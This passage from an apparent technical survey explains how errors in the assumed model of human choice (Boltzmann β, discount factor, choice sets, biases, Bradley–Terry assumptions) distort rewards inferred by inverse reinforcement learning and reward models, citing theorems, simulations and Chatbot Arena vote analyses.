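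The looser version allows a much wider range of mistakes. The Boltzmann learner identifies the best policies correctly as long as the person takes every action sometimes and, in every state, the best actions are the ones she takes most often. Her mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern. The mixed population meets this condition, and the learner did identify their favourite option. Simon's satisficer doesn't, because he takes the second-best option as often as the best.

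| Error in a Boltzmann learner's model | Best policies | Order of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong β | Correct | Correct |
| Wrong pattern of mistakes, but best actions most common | Correct | May be wrong |
| Wrong discount factor or environment | May be wrong | May be wrong |

The two noisy models are not in general robust to each other. A driver who follows maximum causal entropy may favour a road just because it leads to more good routes, as in the example of counting routes and turns. This breaks the condition that her most common actions are her best ones. The noisy models still do better than a model of perfect choice, which Skalse and Abate prove is not robust to any misspecification.

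### Small errors about the world

Skalse and Abate show that if the learner is even slightly wrong about the environment or the discount factor, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be within a distance of 0.5 of the true one, and they regard 0.5 as very large. This holds whichever environment or discount factor we use to compare the two reward functions. The results cover any choice model that is unaffected by the two kinds of change described above, so a more realistic model of human error won't usually avoid the problem.

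However, the proofs rely on several reward functions fitting the same behaviour. Suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and the person's is 0.91. If we judge the inferred reward at 0.91, the learner can't rule out café rewards that cancel at 0.9 but not at 0.91. If we judge it at 0.9, the person's behaviour doesn't reveal café rewards that cancel only at 0.91. Either way, some reward functions that fit the data are badly wrong. Skalse and Abate's theorems don't show that a learner with a discount factor of 0.9 will typically infer something terrible, especially if it prefers small rewards, but they can't rule it out.

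Skalse and Abate also prove that, for any continuous choice model, an arbitrarily small change in the policy can turn the inferred reward into nearly its opposite. Suppose option A is better than option B by 0.02 and β is 1, so the person picks A 50.5 per cent of the time. If some quirk lowers this to 49.5 per cent, the learner concludes that B is better by 0.02. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof uses only reward functions very close to zero, which they think may be unlikely in practice. The mistake won't matter much to a person who is nearly indifferent, but nearly random choices can also come from someone with strong preferences and a low β, to whom it matters a great deal.

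### An adversarial person

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) asks whether a nearly correct choice model leads to a nearly correct reward. It measures the error in the choice model by the relative entropy between the true and assumed policies, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters, such as the weights on road counts. The learner estimates these parameters by maximum likelihood.

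Their Theorem 2 gives a pessimistic answer for continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. They prove that for any assumed model, any dataset and any number ε above zero, there could be a person whose true parameters are far from the inferred ones. This person's policy would stay within ε of the assumed one in every state and for every reward function, and each recorded action would be the one the person was most likely to take. The theorem states that the squared error exceeds half the largest possible squared distance between two sets of parameters.

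The factor of one half can't be right in every case. If the only parameter lies between 0 and 1 and the learner infers 0.5, the squared error can't exceed 0.25. The paper's construction always allows a squared error of about a quarter of the largest squared distance, so the main point still holds.

In their illustration, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. She gets more reward from low numbers if the parameter θ is near 0 and from high numbers if it is near 1. The learner sees her pick 1 and infers that θ is near 1. θ is actually near 0, but she greatly overestimates the value of numbers in a tiny interval around 1, where her probability density is a billion times what the learner's model predicts. If the interval is 10⁻¹² wide, she picks a number from it about three times in 10,000, and the relative entropy between her actual policy and the one the learner assumes is only about 0.006.

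Hong and colleagues call this construction adversarial because it puts the person's quirks exactly where the data happen to be. For example, she is drawn to 1 but has no special interest in 0.999. The recorded actions are the most likely ones only in that the density peaks there, and the peaks are so narrow that she rarely chooses from them. If the peaks hold 0.03 per cent of her probability in total, about one in 10³⁵² datasets of a hundred independent choices will fall entirely inside them.

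### When better models give better rewards

Their Theorem 3 is the optimistic counterpart. It assumes that both policies are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. This means that if we plot the logarithm of any action's probability against the parameters, the graph curves downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. The theorem then states that

expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × D(true policy‖assumed policy),

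where D is the relative entropy at the true reward, averaged over the states that the person visits. Hong and colleagues also assume that the true parameters are the only ones that fit the data best under the true model, which sets aside ambiguity and sampling error.

The published proof has a gap. It treats an average over the person's actual choices as a relative entropy at the inferred parameters, which would be correct only if the person had chosen with those parameters. For unlimited data, a shorter argument gives the same result. The assumed model's average log loss is lowest at the inferred parameters. Because of the curvature, the loss at the true parameters is higher by at least c/2 times the squared distance between the two sets of parameters. The increase is at most D, because no forecast has a lower expected log loss than the person's own probabilities. So c/2 times the squared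 distance is at most D. This argument requires log-concavity only of the assumed model.

How useful the limit is depends on c. Suppose a person chooses between two options, and on 2 per cent of occasions she isn't paying attention and picks at random. Otherwise she is Boltzmann-rational with a β of 1. The learner knows β but not that she has lapses. In this table, c is the smallest curvature for reward differences up to the true one:

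| True difference | Relative entropy | Inferred difference | Squared error | Limit from Theorem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .00005 | 0.98 | .0005 | .0006 |
| 3 | .0009 | 2.82 | .034 | .038 |
| 5 | .005 | 4.08 | .84 | 1.6 |
| 8 | .025 | 4.56 | 11.8 | 152 |

The lapses hardly matter when the preference is weak, but they hide how strong a strong preference is. However much better one option is, the learner never infers a difference above 4.6. A model that is almost right can therefore be badly wrong about what people care about most. This can happen even when the person isn't adversarial, because when she almost always picks the better option, a slightly larger difference barely changes her behaviour, so the curve is nearly flat and c is close to zero. If rewards can be arbitrarily large, no positive c works for the Boltzmann rule.

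Log-concavity can also fail because the curve has two peaks. Hong and colleagues give the example of a small grid in which going up is worth θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger. Going up is the best action if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. If the best alternative is worth 6, a Boltzmann-rational person will go up 95 per cent of the time whether θ is 1 or 9. Even if other evidence slightly favoured the true value, a small error in the model could change the estimate from 1 to 9.

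Hong and colleagues reconcile their two theorems by noting that the adversarial person isn't log-concave, because her probabilities jump at one value of the parameters. The shorter argument suggests that the choice of dataset matters more. Theorem 2 concerns one dataset chosen to mislead, whereas Theorem 3 averages over the datasets the person would produce. If a learner with a log-concave model watched the adversarial person long enough, its estimate would return to within the limit.

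### Why the two papers seem to disagree

Hong and colleagues also prove that a small error in the discount factor or the environment causes at most a proportionally small gap between the policies. If Theorem 3 applies, the error in the reward is also small. Skalse and Abate prove that no such guarantee exists. The results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of parameters fits best, which excludes the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate's proofs depend on. The guarantee is also numerically weak. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors near 0.9, the limit on the relative entropy is about 800 times the error in the discount factor. Keeping that limit below 0.1 would require knowing the discount factor to within about 0.0001.

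The papers also measure error differently. In the near-indifference example, mistaking +0.02 for −0.02 gives a squared error of only 0.0016 but a distance of 1 on Skalse and Abate's scale. Mistaking 8 for 4.56 gives a large squared error, yet the learner still ranks the two options correctly. Skalse and Abate criticise parameter distance on these grounds. Their measure is better for a robot that will optimise the inferred reward in the same environment. But if the robot has to weigh that reward against something else, such as another person's wishes, the size of the reward matters too.

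*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that when rewards are weighted sums of features, an entropy-based learner's estimate approaches the best-fitting parameters, with squared error shrinking in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations, even if the choice model is wrong. Earlier bounds on such a learner's error in fitting the demonstrations shrank only in proportion to 1/√n. But if the model is wrong, the best-fitting parameters needn't be the person's own. For the person with lapses and a true difference of 8, the estimate would still approach 4.56 instead of 8, only faster.

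*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) is more encouraging about errors in the environment model. It considers learners that see only part of the state and have to estimate the rest. With suitable regularisation, the resulting bias in the reward parameters shrinks with the square root of the estimation error, so halving the bias requires cutting the estimation error to a quarter. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) removes the ambiguity by adopting a convention that anchors the reward, then bounds the remaining error. An error in the logarithm of the estimated policy carries over to the reward, multiplied by a factor that includes 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. Rare actions matter so much because a small change in a low probability can change its logarithm a lot. In the last row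 of the table, the lapses raise the probability of the worse option only from .0003 to .01, but its logarithm rises by 3.4.

### Good predictions from false rewards

Good predictions don't guarantee that a learner has inferred the right reward function, because a model can predict well even when its hidden variables are wrong. Suppose a driver who cares only about time crosses a river by a bridge every day because she hasn't heard about a new tunnel that would save her ten minutes. The learner assumes that she knows about both routes and has a β of 0.5 per minute. Its model gives her a probability of .007 of taking the bridge if she cares only about time, and .92 if she also likes the bridge as much as saving 15 minutes. After 20 trips, the evidence favours the false hypothesis that she likes the bridge by more than 10⁴² to 1.

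More trips would only strengthen the mistake. Testing the model on held-out trips, as Ziebart and colleagues did with the taxis, would strengthen it too, because she didn't know about the tunnel on those trips either. The false reward gives wrong predictions only when something relevant changes. Once a colleague mentions the tunnel, she will almost always use it, but the learner will still expect her to take the bridge.

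It is therefore better to test a model's predictions in many different circumstances than in the ones it was trained on, but even these tests may not distinguish a compulsion from a preference. Someone who bites her nails may do it at work, at home and on holiday, and continue after reading about the harm. A reward function that places value on nail-biting would predict her behaviour well in all these settings, although she wishes she could stop. To tell that her nail-biting is a compulsion, the learner needs evidence or assumptions about what causes it.

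*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites work by Skalse and Abate and by Hong and colleagues as evidence that inference with a fixed choice model can be brittle. It proposes collecting behaviour on tasks with known rewards and using it to learn a direct mapping from behaviour to reward. This approach still requires people to behave in much the same way on tasks where their rewards are unknown.

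### Does the source of the model matter?

None of these theorems requires the choice model to come from the principle of maximum entropy. Skalse and Abate's results about β hold whether we derive the Boltzmann rule from Jaynes's principle, from Luce's axiom or from costly information. Many of their negative results cover models that have nothing to do with entropy, and Theorem 2 of Hong and colleagues allows any assumed model. A better justification for the rule doesn't help a designer avoid these limits unless it is also evidence that people follow the rule.

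The exponential form does have one advantage when the reward is a weighted sum of counts over a fixed list of options. The logarithm of a Boltzmann probability then never curves upwards as the weights change, so it can't have two separate peaks. This result doesn't cover Hong and colleagues' grid, but only because the grid's reward isn't a weighted sum. However, the advantage comes from the formula, however we derive it, and is generally lost when the reward model is a neural network.

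The form of the choice model also determines how much an observer can learn from a person's mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still finding out what they like. If the observer assumes only that a person's average loss from wrong choices shrinks to zero, it can learn which action is best, but no method is guaranteed to recover the values of the others. If it assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational with a known β, and that her estimates of the rewards converge to the truth, it can recover those values too, once a convention fixes the total of all the values. The extra information about how much better one option is than another therefore comes from the assumed pattern of her mistakes.

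## How far does it mislead in experiments and in practice?

Most tests of the Boltzmann rule measure how well it predicts behaviour, and by that standard it does well. On the taxi trips that Ziebart and colleagues held back from training, the full results were:

| Method | Average route distance matched | Trips at least 90 per cent matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.4 per cent | 43.1 per cent |
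| Maximum margin | 75.3 per cent | 46.6 per cent |
| Exponential rule at each turn, most likely route | 77.3 per cent | 50.4 per cent |
| Exponential rule at each turn, cheapest route | 77.7 per cent | 50.8 per cent |
| Maximum entropy over whole routes | 78.8 per cent | 53.0 per cent |

The maximum margin method finds weights that make the drivers' routes score as far above the alternatives as possible, without assigning probabilities to routes. It still comes within 3.5 points of the best method, and a guess based only on travel time comes within 6.4.

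These methods make different assumptions about how drivers err but predict similar routes, so the scores are weak evidence about what the drivers wanted. To judge the inferred rewards, we need cases where somebody knows the true ones.

### People with other biases

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people and chose their rewards, because real people's reports of what they want may be biased too.

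A rational planner values each action by its expected reward plus the discounted value of what follows, then takes the action with the highest value. Chan and colleagues altered one part of this calculation at a time. Some of their simulated people looked only a few steps ahead, some overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and some thought they could control random events. The researchers put these simulated people in 20 randomly generated environments with ten states and two actions each. The learner gave 64 reward functions equal prior probability and applied Bayes's rule exactly, so any failure had to come from its choice model.

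The score was the log loss on the true reward function. A learner that ignores the behaviour and keeps its prior scores log 64, or 4.16. Learners that treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational with a β of 10 did far worse than learners with the right model, and in some cases worse than a learner that kept its prior.

A learner can end up with a worse estimate of someone's rewards after observing them than it had before. In one of the paper's examples, a walker on a grid plans only a few steps ahead, so she heads for a small reward nearby instead of a larger one farther away. The learner assumes that she considered both and concludes that the far reward can't be much better than the near one.

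In a simplified version, suppose the near reward is worth 1, the far one is worth either 1 or 4 with equal prior probability, and the learner's β is 1. A Boltzmann-rational walker would choose the near reward only 4.7 per cent of the time if the far one were worth 4, and half the time if the two were equal. One walk to the near reward therefore gives odds of 10.5 to 1 that they are equal, and three walks give odds of nearly 1,200 to 1. If the far reward is worth 4, the learner is then almost certain, wrongly, that the two are equal. A learner that modelled the walker as unable to see that far would still assign equal probability to 1 and 4.

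A rough model of the bias was often enough to avoid the worst errors. Learners given the type of bias but not its strength beat the Boltzmann learner in many cases. Learners given the wrong kind of short-sightedness did too, for example when they modeled a person as discounting the future heavily but she stopped planning after a fixed number of steps.

Biases can even help a learner that models them correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whichever reward function they had, and the learner's log loss was 1.383, barely below the 1.386 (log 4) it would get by guessing. When drivers planned only three steps ahead, the loss fell to 0.690, because those who cared most about speed overtook by going off the road.

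All of these results come from simulated people, and Chan and colleagues deliberately varied the biases from mild to extreme. The experiments show that the Boltzmann assumption can do serious damage, but not how often it does so with real people.

### The wrong choice set

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who notices only the more expensive of two packets of peanuts, because it has flashy packaging. A robot that assumes she compared both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

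They tested such mistakes on four 20-by-20 grids with patches of lava. The simulated person always picked the best route in her own choice set, so she made no errors for the robot to misinterpret. The robot applied the Boltzmann rule with a different choice set. For each kind of mismatch, they drew six random pairs of choice sets per grid. They measured regret, which is how much less of the person's true reward the robot earned than it would have if it had known her actual options.

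| Mismatch | Mean regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Sets partly overlap, both include the best route | −0.001 | 1.2 |
| Robot's set has all her routes plus others, including the best | 0.228 | 1.6 |
| Sets partly overlap, only the robot's includes the best route | 2.059 | 24.7 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of mismatch, so in most cases the robot's behaviour was no worse. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases of very high regret, which can happen when the person's choice is the worst route in the robot's set.

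For instance, suppose a person who dislikes lava can only take routes that cross nine or ten squares of it, and she takes the one with nine. If each square changes the reward by one point and β is 1, a robot that knows her options gets odds of 2.7 to 1 that she dislikes lava. If the robot instead believes her options were zero, three or nine squares, she seems to have chosen the route with the most lava, and the robot gets odds of about 8,500 to 1 that she likes it.

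In a separate test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as the end of a task. The robot also considered routes that stopped elsewhere. This mismatch alone left the robot with a badly wrong belief and a regret of 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large choice set for the robot, because the person's choice is then less likely to be the worst in it. This is reasonable when the robot might otherwise miss options the person had. However, a large set can contain many near-duplicates, which also distort the inferred reward.

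### When the model is nearly right

The simulations by Hong and colleagues are more encouraging. They used three small grids with lava, a distant goal and a nearer stopping point worth 1. The learner had to infer only the value of the goal. Moves did not go as intended 30 per cent of the time. Some simulated people underestimated this risk, and others discounted the future too heavily, but the learner assumed that they did neither. The error in the inferred reward was small when the learner's model of the person's policy was close to the actual policy, and it grew as the gap between them widened.

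The researchers found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft on a pad. The unknown number was the pad's horizontal position. The simulated players either misjudged the power of their thrusters or had not finished learning the game.

Hong and colleagues also collected games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed skilled play would presumably infer that the pad was closer to the middle than it was. They trained a policy to imitate the ten players, used it to generate behaviour, and then changed the learner's model of the player in steps from near-perfect play towards the imitation. The inferred pad position became more accurate as the model got closer to the imitation.

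The error in the inferred reward shrank steadily as the learner's model approached the policy that had produced the behaviour, with no sign that a small mistake in the model could cause a huge one in the reward. The inference was bound to be good once the two matched, but the steady improvement before then is good evidence that the adversarial cases in their theorem are unusual. However, the learner had only one number to infer, so it had few ways to go wrong. The experiments also don't show how close the Boltzmann rule is to human behaviour in other tasks, and it was far from how Chan and colleagues' short-sighted people behaved.

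People who are still learning what they want pose a harder problem than people who are still learning a game. Abdel Sadek and colleagues can find such a person's favourite option with a very simple predictor, which assumes that her latest choice is her favourite. With rewards between 0 and 1, its total loss exceeds hers by at most 1. However, a viewer who always watches the same film may like every film equally or only that one. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational mistakes will still draw a conclusion from her choices, even if she doesn't make such mistakes. These results are purely theoretical and don't establish how real viewers learn.

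### Guessing how reliable people are

Many systems set β to 1 by default. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) compared this default with a β fitted to each type of feedback (demonstrations, comparisons or decisions about when to stop a robot). It first estimated β from simulated people pursuing four known reward functions, with five pieces of feedback for each. It then used that β to infer an unknown reward from five new pieces of feedback.

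When people were much less reliable than the default assumes, the fitted β led to much better decisions and did about as well as the true β. Setting β too high was more harmful than setting it too low. We can see why from a single mistake. Suppose someone picks the worse of two options that differ by two points, and the learner is comparing the truth with the hypothesis that the values are the other way round:

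| Assumed β | Odds against the truth after one mistake |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 403 to 1 |

Ghosal and colleagues also offer a flawed proof that setting β too low does no harm when people choose perfectly. They argue that the true reward function is then among the most probable ones for any β, but they leave out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. With the denominator included, a reward function with larger gaps between options can make perfect choices more probable than the true one does. The experiments are therefore better evidence for guessing a low β than the proof is.

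A fitted β also helped with some biases that the Boltzmann rule doesn't describe. It improved inference from short-sighted people and from people who cared only about the best moment of an experience, though it usually did much worse than a correct model of the bias. It didn't help with optimists. The β that best fitted an optimist varied with the reward function, so a value estimated on known tasks didn't carry over to new ones.

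In another test of the method, seven people gave demonstrations through an awkward, slippery interface and also answered comparisons. Fitting β improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The sample is tiny, but the result makes sense, since the same person can be reliable at one task and clumsy at another.

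One person can also attend to some aspects of a task and neglect others. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider someone teaching a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee. She keeps the mug away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it comes to a bystander. A learner with a single β may conclude that she doesn't mind the mug passing near people. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β, so a neglected feature can have a β of zero. Their robot discards what the demonstrations suggest about neglected features and asks the person to compare trajectories that differ in them.

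In simulations, this improved average performance by 13 per cent after five questions, compared with the standard method. It also worked in a study with 12 people. The researchers told them what the robot should optimise, so the true reward was known. Telling participants which feature to focus on helped further. But in this study the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, which in practice it would have to work out from the demonstrations.

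### Biased labels for language models

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Bradley–Terry as the most common basis for reward models, but warns that annotators may prefer a response because it is longer, or reward confidence in a wrong answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defends the model only as useful "because it gives a simple loss", not because it captures everything that affects people's preferences.

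If annotators share a bias, the errors don't average out. In a well-known example, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most of them then judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. The varying β of Horter and colleagues is meant to reduce the influence of such answers. If D is the language model's estimate of the probability of bias, the comparison gets

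β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D))),

where t is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls once D passes it.

To test this, they used a dataset of almost 30,000 questions designed to trigger cognitive biases. They simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer in a set proportion of cases, trained language models on the resulting labels, and counted how often the models gave the unbiased answer:

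| Biased labels for each unbiased one | Fixed β of 1 | Varying β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9 per cent | 82.7 per cent |
| 3 | 1.8 per cent | 67.6 per cent |
| 5 | 1.8 per cent | 53.5 per cent |

Before this training, the language model gave the unbiased answer 42.4 per cent of the time. The researchers also tried fixed β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 with the three-to-one labels, and none of them helped. We should expect this, because if the biased answer wins three comparisons out of four, the best-fitting reward model puts it ahead by log 3 divided by β, which is positive for every β. The order can change if β varies between comparisons. When the two rewards are equal, each comparison raises the winner's reward in proportion to the comparison's β, so one unbiased label with a β of 0.9 outweighs three biased ones with a β of 0.1.

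The improvement therefore comes from the language model's knowledge of biases, which the labels don't contain. The trained model's score rose by over 80 points for the 21 biases that the language model recognised with more than 85 per cent accuracy, but by a point at most for the four that it recognised less than 55 per cent of the time. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism in letting a language model decide which of people's stated preferences to discount, but they defend the practice for biases that psychologists have documented thoroughly. Their experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on the labels of real annotators, whose biases may be subtler and harder to tell apart from unusual opinions.

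### Votes that break the formula

Large collections of real votes now make it possible to test the Bradley–Terry formula directly. Chatbot Arena is a public site where people see answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. It ranks the models by their Bradley–Terry scores. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million of its votes on 129 models. They fitted

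log odds that i beats j = k × (score of i − score of j),

with a separate k for each kind of pair. Bradley–Terry requires k to be the same for all pairs, so they set it to 1 for unrelated models and estimated it for the others:

| Pair | k | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Different sizes in one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Other models from one laboratory | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

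The stronger of two related models thus beats the weaker more often than their scores imply. For example, the larger version of Llama 3 won 64.7 per cent of 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller one, while their results against other models implied 60.3 per cent. The effect held up in many checks, including different treatments of ties and different selections of prompts. A smaller set of votes from 2025 also suggested it.

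The random utility model explains this if the hidden disturbances are correlated. Whatever makes a voter like or dislike one version's answer will often apply to the other version too, so it cancels in the comparison and makes the difference in quality easier to see. If disturbances are uncorrelated for unrelated models, a k of 1.37 implies a correlation of about 0.47 between versions. Bakshi and colleagues note that differences between voters could produce the same pattern, and that the votes don't show which explanation is right.

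This is strong evidence against the exact formula, but correcting for the effect barely changes the order of the models on the leaderboard. The correction matters more to a laboratory measuring how much its new version improves on the old one. The paper cautions that its results don't establish the same failure in reward models. The Arena gives each language model one score across all prompts, while a reward model scores each answer to a particular prompt.

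### Preferences that go round in circles

A more serious failure occurs when no ranking fits the votes. Suppose a third of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) uses such a cycle to show that Bradley–Terry can fail for a group even when it fits every member.

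Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what the usual method infers in such cases. As with the driver's routes, it returns the closest model in relative entropy, but here each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data. The inferred rewards can therefore depend on which comparisons the designer happened to collect. If all three pairs in the cycle are equally common, A, B and C get equal rewards. If one pair makes up 80 per cent of the data and the others 10 per cent each, the order is as follows:

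| Most common comparison | Inferred order, best first |
|---|---|
| A with B | A, C, B |
| B with C | B, A, C |
| A with C | C, B, A |

In the top row, the reward model prefers A to C, although two thirds of annotators prefer C to A.

Pukdee and colleagues also prove that Bradley–Terry fits exactly if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected answers come independently from two fixed distributions. A dataset designer can arrange this by always taking the preferred answer from a good model and the rejected one from a bad model. A good fit to such data is evidence about how the designer built the dataset rather than about how people choose.

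Developers who label training data with language models instead of human annotators aren't guaranteed consistent preferences either. Under Bradley–Terry, if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested this condition on several language models and in nearly all cases found violations too large to be sampling noise.

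### Alternatives to Bradley–Terry

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* describes a two-step alternative that doesn't use rewards. The first step learns the probability that people prefer one answer to another, for any pair, without assuming that it comes from a difference in rewards. The second step looks for a Nash equilibrium, which here means a way of answering that no other would beat more than half the time. For the cycle above, the equilibrium is to give each of the three answers a third of the time. This treats the three groups of annotators evenly but doesn't tell us how much anyone likes each answer.

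Other methods score each answer with a list of numbers instead of one. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) discusses a model that computes the preference between two answers from both lists. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of the result, as it should, and the model can represent cyclic preferences.

It isn't clear how much this flexibility helps with real votes. Bakshi and colleagues found that models of this kind predicted new Arena votes barely better than Bradley–Terry. Those votes are pooled across many prompts and people, which may hide cycles on particular prompts. Still, a designer who suspects cycles should check for them before giving up a single reward scale.

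More flexible models can't supply missing information about who prefers what. The win rates in the cycle would be the same if there were no groups and every annotator chose A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that, when annotators differ, pairwise comparisons can't reveal the mix of preferences, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. Asking annotators to rank all three answers would quickly distinguish the two cases, because each group always gives the same ranking.

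### Errors that reverse the conclusion

Whether an error is tolerable depends largely on whether it changes the order of the options or only the distances between them. The Arena votes give the wrong odds between related models but nearly the right order, which is enough for picking the best model but not for deciding whether a better model is worth twice the price. A β that is too low is also tolerable if the learner only needs the ranking and has plenty of evidence. A β that is too high can reverse the ranking after a single mistake, but further evidence will usually correct it as long as people choose the better option more often.

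More observations of the same situation don't help when people regularly choose the worse option for a reason that the model leaves out. The short-sighted walker, the person hemmed in by lava and the annotators who share a bias all do this, and each new observation makes the learner more confident in the wrong ranking. As with the driver who hadn't heard about the tunnel, only a change in the situation is likely to expose the mistake. If we moved the larger reward into the walker's sight, she would go straight to it, and the equal rewards that the learner had inferred would no longer explain her behavior.
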